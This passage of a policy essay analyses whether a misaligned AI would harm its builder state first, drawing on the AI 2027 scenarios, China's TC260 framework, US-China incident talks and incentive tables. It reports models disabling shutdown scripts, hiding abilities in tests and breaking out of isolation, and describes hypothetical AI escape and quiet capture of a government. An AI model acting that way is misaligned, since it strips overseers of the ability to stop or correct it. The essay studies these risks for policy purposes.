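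This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the writers are connected. According to the biographies that Kokotajlo and colleagues provide, Larsen did safety research at MIRI, Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, and founded the Center for AI Policy, which later published the comparison between a misaligned AI and a missile that explodes on the launch pad. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* praises the scenario and calls the race ending the scenario's only realistic path. According to Cognitive Revolution's *Blueprint for AI Armageddon*, Clymer works at Redwood Research, which helped investigate the incident on which Amodei based his warning. The writers have read and discussed many of the same arguments, including Bostrom's treacherous turn, so it isn't surprising that their fictional AIs tend to hide before they strike.

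Most of the scenarios also come from the United States and concern a leading American company. The same country therefore develops the AI, hosts it and has the strongest military, so a reader can't tell which of these roles makes it a target. The slowdown ending is the useful exception, because in it China has a misaligned AI but isn't the strongest power. Its government falls partly because it is weaker than its rival. A scenario set in a country such as France or South Korea, with the system running on rented American machines, would separate the three roles better.

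A scenario's authors also choose its outcome. Lifland told AXRP that the team forced itself to give the AIs a specific goal, although it put the chance of that goal at only about 10 or 20 percent. The team also tried to write a good ending that didn't depend on solving alignment within two or three months, but couldn't find one that seemed realistic. This failure reveals something about the team's assumptions, but another group might have succeeded. Experts also disagree on how likely such catastrophes are and how soon they might happen, Veiga (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*.

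Some of the background in *AI 2027* has held up well. It gave American companies 70 percent of the world's AI computing power in August 2027 and China 10 percent, close to Epoch AI's estimates of 72 and 10 percent for the two countries. This match makes the scenario's account of who could shut a system down more credible, but it is not evidence that a misaligned AI would wait until 2030.

A scenario can show that a sequence of events is coherent and what it requires. For Agent-5 to capture the American government quietly, Agent-4 must be able to pass its aims on to a successor, the committee must ignore the warnings, and officials must come to depend on an adviser they can't check. According to Kokotajlo and colleagues, Agent-4 would have more reason to escape if it couldn't reliably shape its successor, and it might also escape if it expected its developer, under pressure from the race with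 China, to respond to its discovery with hasty and ineffective fixes. If it escaped, its next target could be the owner of a data center abroad.

In a scenario where the AI's first move is an open attack on the state that built it, the system would have to be unable to hide or leave, or be about to lose its chance to act, yet still be strong enough to defeat a government and survive the reaction of all the others. This is possible, particularly if the system depends on one enormous data center and its developer is about to shut it down. But these conditions are hard to meet together, because most of the abilities that would help a system defeat a government would also help it deceive that government or get a copy of itself out of the country.

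## Governments' own view of the risk, and their incentives

Neither the Chinese nor the American government appears to have said publicly that a misaligned AI would turn first on the state that built it. Officials in both countries discuss loss of control over AI, but Chinese documents describe it as a danger to humanity, while American officials talk more about staying ahead of China. A government that thought its own country would suffer most would have a strong reason to slow its companies down.

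### China's framework

The most detailed recent Chinese account of the risk is *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which the standards committee TC260 drew up under the guidance of China's internet regulator. The government issued it on September 14, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). In the preface, TC260 warns that AI has begun to speed up its own progress and that people may become unable to foresee or control where it goes.

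The committee gives examples from industry reports. Some models refused to stop when users told them to, and changed or disabled the shutdown script to continue a task. Some hid their abilities during tests. Others broke out of isolation and into real outside systems to improve their test scores. TC260 names no company, but the first and last examples closely match Palisade's shutdown tests and the Hugging Face attack, where the models that misbehaved were American.

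TC260 calls for prompt action against risks to the public's rights, the public interest, national security and human survival. Nothing in this list suggests that a system built in China would endanger China before anyone else. The previous version of the framework, as China Daily quotes it, described a future AI that acquires resources, copies itself and seeks power, "vying with humanity for control". This description is close to instrumental convergence and so fits step 1, but it has the AI competing with humanity rather than with a government.

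President Xi Jinping uses similar language. According to *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026), he has said, most recently to President Trump, that "AI must be kept under human control". The phrase does not specify which humans should have that control.

The particular models that worry the Chinese authorities seem to be foreign ones. The authorities see closed American models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as national security risks, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). TC260 also lists the risk that certain countries will use export controls to cut off chips and software. Both worries are about harm from a foreign system or government, whereas the claim that a misaligned AI would turn first on the state that built it is about harm from a domestic system.

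The framework isn't binding, and TC260 describes promoting innovation as the first priority. Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Sheehan and Singer (2025) examined the framework's previous version in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, for the Carnegie Endowment, and judged that China still gave development more weight than risk, in practice as well as in rhetoric. But they expected China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States would. A draft plan for standards had appeared only four months after the first version.

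Framework 3.0 is probably a fair guide to what Chinese experts think, because it came out at the same annual cybersecurity week as the second version. Sheehan and Singer concluded that the second version was mainly for Chinese officials and developers, partly because the government released it there instead of at the United Nations a week later. Thorbecke, a newspaper columnist, infers from the English version of Framework 3.0 that China wrote it for Western readers, which would make it partly diplomacy, but both earlier versions also had official English translations.

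### What a chatbot says and whether it obeys

If a Chinese chatbot gave a truthful answer about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square, the government would object, but this would not be a step toward loss of control. The chatbot would have done nothing to escape oversight, and engineers could block the topic within hours. It would be a step toward loss of control if an agent that schedules freight trains disabled the script that would shut it down, even if the agent praised the Communist Party whenever anyone asked, because its operators would have lost an important means of stopping it.

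China's binding rules deal mainly with cases like the first. Sheehan and Singer identify control over politically sensitive content as the main reason for the rules, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns. This may help explain why the rules on generative AI exempt models that companies develop but don't offer to the public, since those models can't spread forbidden opinions to the public even if they are dangerous in other ways.

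TC260's Framework 3.0 treats the two fears separately. It covers illegal output in its discussion of attacks on models and faulty training data, and refusal to shut down in its discussion of behavior that departs from expectations. The remedies also differ. The previous version proposed circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations, which would help stop the freight agent but would be a clumsy way to censor a chatbot. Sheehan and Singer point out that the Chinese word *anquan* can mean either safety or security, so a statement about AI *anquan* could refer to either fear.

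The two fears overlap in the Party's concern for its own position. Sheehan and Singer write that the Party fears AI could escape human "and therefore the party's" control. This is their interpretation, not an official statement, but it comes closest to the idea that the state building an AI has something special to lose. The Party tolerates no rival center of power, so it has reason to fear any powerful system that nobody controls.

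But the Party would have the same reason to fear an American system that escaped into Chinese networks. It could also lose power even if Chinese citizens did well, as happens in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. A government that fears for its own survival may therefore be more cautious than it would be if it considered only the danger to its population.

### Washington after the summer's incidents

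Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July, a White House official said that Michael Kratsios, Trump's chief technology adviser, had been briefed and was following events (箫雨, 2026, *OpenAI模型失控引白宫关注，国会议员提出AI紧急关停法案*). Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the incident showed why companies should test their models with government agencies. Before the disclosure, he had already asked developers of the most powerful models to submit them to the National Security Agency before release. Six House members from both parties proposed independent safety audits.

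Tucker (2026) reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that by early August the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures, while lawmakers criticised its strategy as "ad-hoc". The secrecy makes it hard to know what officials expect to happen.

The administration's leaders have mostly been reassuring in public. After Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September, Vice President JD Vance told reporters, "I don't think Americans should be scared of anything." He added that companies begging for regulation looked to him like "a bit of a Trojan horse" (Sunil, *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*, 2026). He later compared attempts to regulate AI to the official response to COVID-19 (Vedomosti, *Вэнс сравнил попытки регулировать ИИ с мерами во время пандемии COVID-19*, 2026). Trump wrote that the only guardrail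 AI needed was a strong and smart president.

Vance said the administration was concerned about AI and wanted to regulate it intelligently. He also called on Congress and the White House to agree on rules that would address the risks while keeping the United States ahead of China, according to IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026). His suspicion of the firms' motives is reasonable up to a point, since large companies can benefit from rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow, but their warnings can still be true.

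None of these statements is about which country would suffer if control of AI failed. Trump boasted that his administration had stopped people in the AI industry, including Amodei, from doing harmful things. This fits the part of step 2 about the government's power over developers, but he was describing a conflict with executives, not with AI systems.

Officials may be more worried in private. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* profile of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that describes a standing effort within the administration to monitor AI risks, including runaway systems. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, two of whom are former US officials, visited Shanghai and Beijing in April to discuss loss of control, and argued there that neither country could manage the risk alone.

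### The incident channel

Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York on September 20. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the two countries were considering a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threatened national security. Xi's state visit later that week produced eight agreements, including one that set up a regular dialogue on AI and a communication channel for AI incidents, according to *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026).

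Both governments confirmed the channel, though the summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Bessent said on November 10 that the dialogue would guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The two sides expected to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

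Bessent wants the United States and China to be able to warn each other promptly about serious incidents involving their own models. A week after his speech, public statements still didn't specify who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen and agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement covers military uses of AI, so it would do little about a company's system that escaped during training.

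If both governments believed that an escaped AI would harm only the country that built it, the other country would have much less need for a warning. A channel makes more sense if the harm could cross borders, or if one country might blame the other for an attack that no government ordered, as participants in RAND's exercise might have done. The agreement is therefore mild evidence that both governments see a danger to countries other than the builder.

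A country that used the channel would have to admit to its main rival that it had lost control of a powerful system, perhaps before it had fixed the problem. Thorbecke recalls that Beijing declined the Pentagon's call on a crisis line during the 2023 spy-balloon dispute. A government also can't report an incident its companies haven't noticed, and OpenAI was slow to connect the Hugging Face attack with its own tests.

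### Who has reason to stop a dangerous project

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to sabotage rival AI projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they argue that if one state loses control of a superintelligence, every state is in danger. Other states therefore can't assume that only the builder would suffer from its mistake.

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that racing to build superintelligence is self-defeating for a state. If the winner would gain a decisive military advantage, which is the usual reason for racing, then rivals have a strong reason to use force before the project succeeds. A system powerful enough to defeat a rival's armed forces would also be a grave danger to the country that built it if it escaped control. Even if the builder kept control, whoever commanded the system might have enough power to undermine democracy at home.

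Both arguments can be true, because a disaster could ruin the builder and everyone else. Neither requires the builder to suffer first or most. *The Manhattan Trap* requires only that the builder can expect to lose more than it gains. The builder's share of the harm affects that calculation when the damage is limited.

Suppose a project has a 10 percent chance of causing 100 units of harm, and brings 4 units of benefit to the state that builds it. The expected harm is 10 units. If 60 percent of the harm would fall at home, the state's expected loss is 6 units, so it should hold back. If only 20 percent would fall at home, its expected loss is 2 units, so it does better to go ahead.

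| Share of harm at home | Builder's expected loss | Builder's net result | Other states' expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6 | −2 | 4 |
| 40% | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| 20% | 2 | +2 | 8 |

When the harm is concentrated in the state that builds the AI, that state has more reason for caution and other states have less at stake. If only 20 percent of the harm falls on the builder, the other states can expect to lose 8 units from a project that is worth only 2 to the builder. They could in principle pay the builder 3 units to stop, which would leave everyone better off. But each state might leave the payment to the others, and a builder that had been paid once could threaten to start again.

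If the United States bore a quarter of the harm, in line with its share of world output, its expected loss would be 2.5. That is less than the gain of 4, so a purely selfish government would go ahead. A country with 2 percent of world output would expect to lose only 0.2 and would have even less reason to stop. Believing that the builder would suffer most is reassuring in one way, because it would give builders a reason to be careful. If that belief is wrong, builders may be less careful than other countries would like.

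A builder that expects to lose 2 units has the same reason to go ahead whether it is hit first or last. Being hit first would matter only if it gave the builder less time to prepare and so increased its loss.

How harm is divided between countries doesn't matter in an extinction, because the builder loses everything regardless of what happens elsewhere. If its own destruction counts as a loss of 100 units, a 10 percent chance of extinction is an expected loss of 10, and the builder should hold back. *The Manhattan Trap* is therefore most persuasive about the worst disasters, where the builder has a strong reason for caution even if the harm isn't concentrated in its own country.

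### Why a state might go ahead anyway

Leaders may underestimate the danger. If 60 percent of the harm would fall at home, the project breaks even when the chance of disaster is about 7 percent. If the true risk were 10 percent but a president believed it was 5 percent, the president would expect 3 units of harm at home, less than the project's gain, and would approve it. Leaders who expect to be out of office before anything goes wrong may also give the harm less weight than the gain. Eric Xu, a rotating chairman of Huawei, has suggested that Chinese developers may need to speed up before they can feel the risks that American companies describe. A government that followed this advice would be relying partly on building more advanced AI to learn how dangerous it is.

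Companies also make many of these decisions, and their losses differ from their country's. Suppose the developer receives 3 of the 4 units of gain and would lose 5 units in a disaster because it would go bankrupt. Its expected loss is half a unit, so it has a strong commercial reason to proceed even when the country should hold back. The problem grows with the number of developers. China alone has nearly 1,000 large language models, according to Bloomberg Intelligence figures that Thorbecke cites.

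Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman recently called for a slowdown and Vance resisted, which doesn't fit this account very well. Executives may fear for their own lives as well as their companies, or hope that rules will bind their competitors too. The state can also overrule a company, as the Commerce Department did in June, and it is still responsible if it leaves the decision to companies.

Governments' fear of falling behind is probably the most serious difficulty. When Amodei proposed slowing development worldwide, Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the technology research group Omdia, said that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies. Su called AI a "core sovereignty capability", according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026). Beijing has dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering" and sees calls to slow down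 as an attempt to hold China back.

To include this fear in the example, suppose two rival states can each build a project like the one above. A state that holds back while its rival builds loses 3 units by falling behind. Each state also bears half the harm the other's project causes abroad. The table shows one state's expected result.

| What the two states do | 60% of harm falls on the builder | 20% of harm falls on the builder |
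|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| It builds, its rival holds back | −2 | +2 |
| It holds back, its rival builds | −5 | −7 |
| Both build | −4 | −2 |

In both columns, a state that expects its rival to build does better to build as well, so fear of being second can override the caution that concentrated harm would otherwise produce. If the rival holds back, the state has no reason to cheat when 60 percent of the harm would fall at home, because building alone would leave it 2 units worse off. At 20 percent, building alone would leave it 2 units better off, so it would be tempted to cheat even if it completely trusted its rival.

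If harm fell mainly on the builder, the United States and China would find it easier to keep an agreement to slow down. Each would need to believe that its own projects put it at risk and be confident that the other was holding back. The incident channel may help a little with that belief, because reports of real failures could change what leaders expect. It does much less to show that the other country is holding back, because a country that never sends an alert may have stopped building or may not be reporting its failures.
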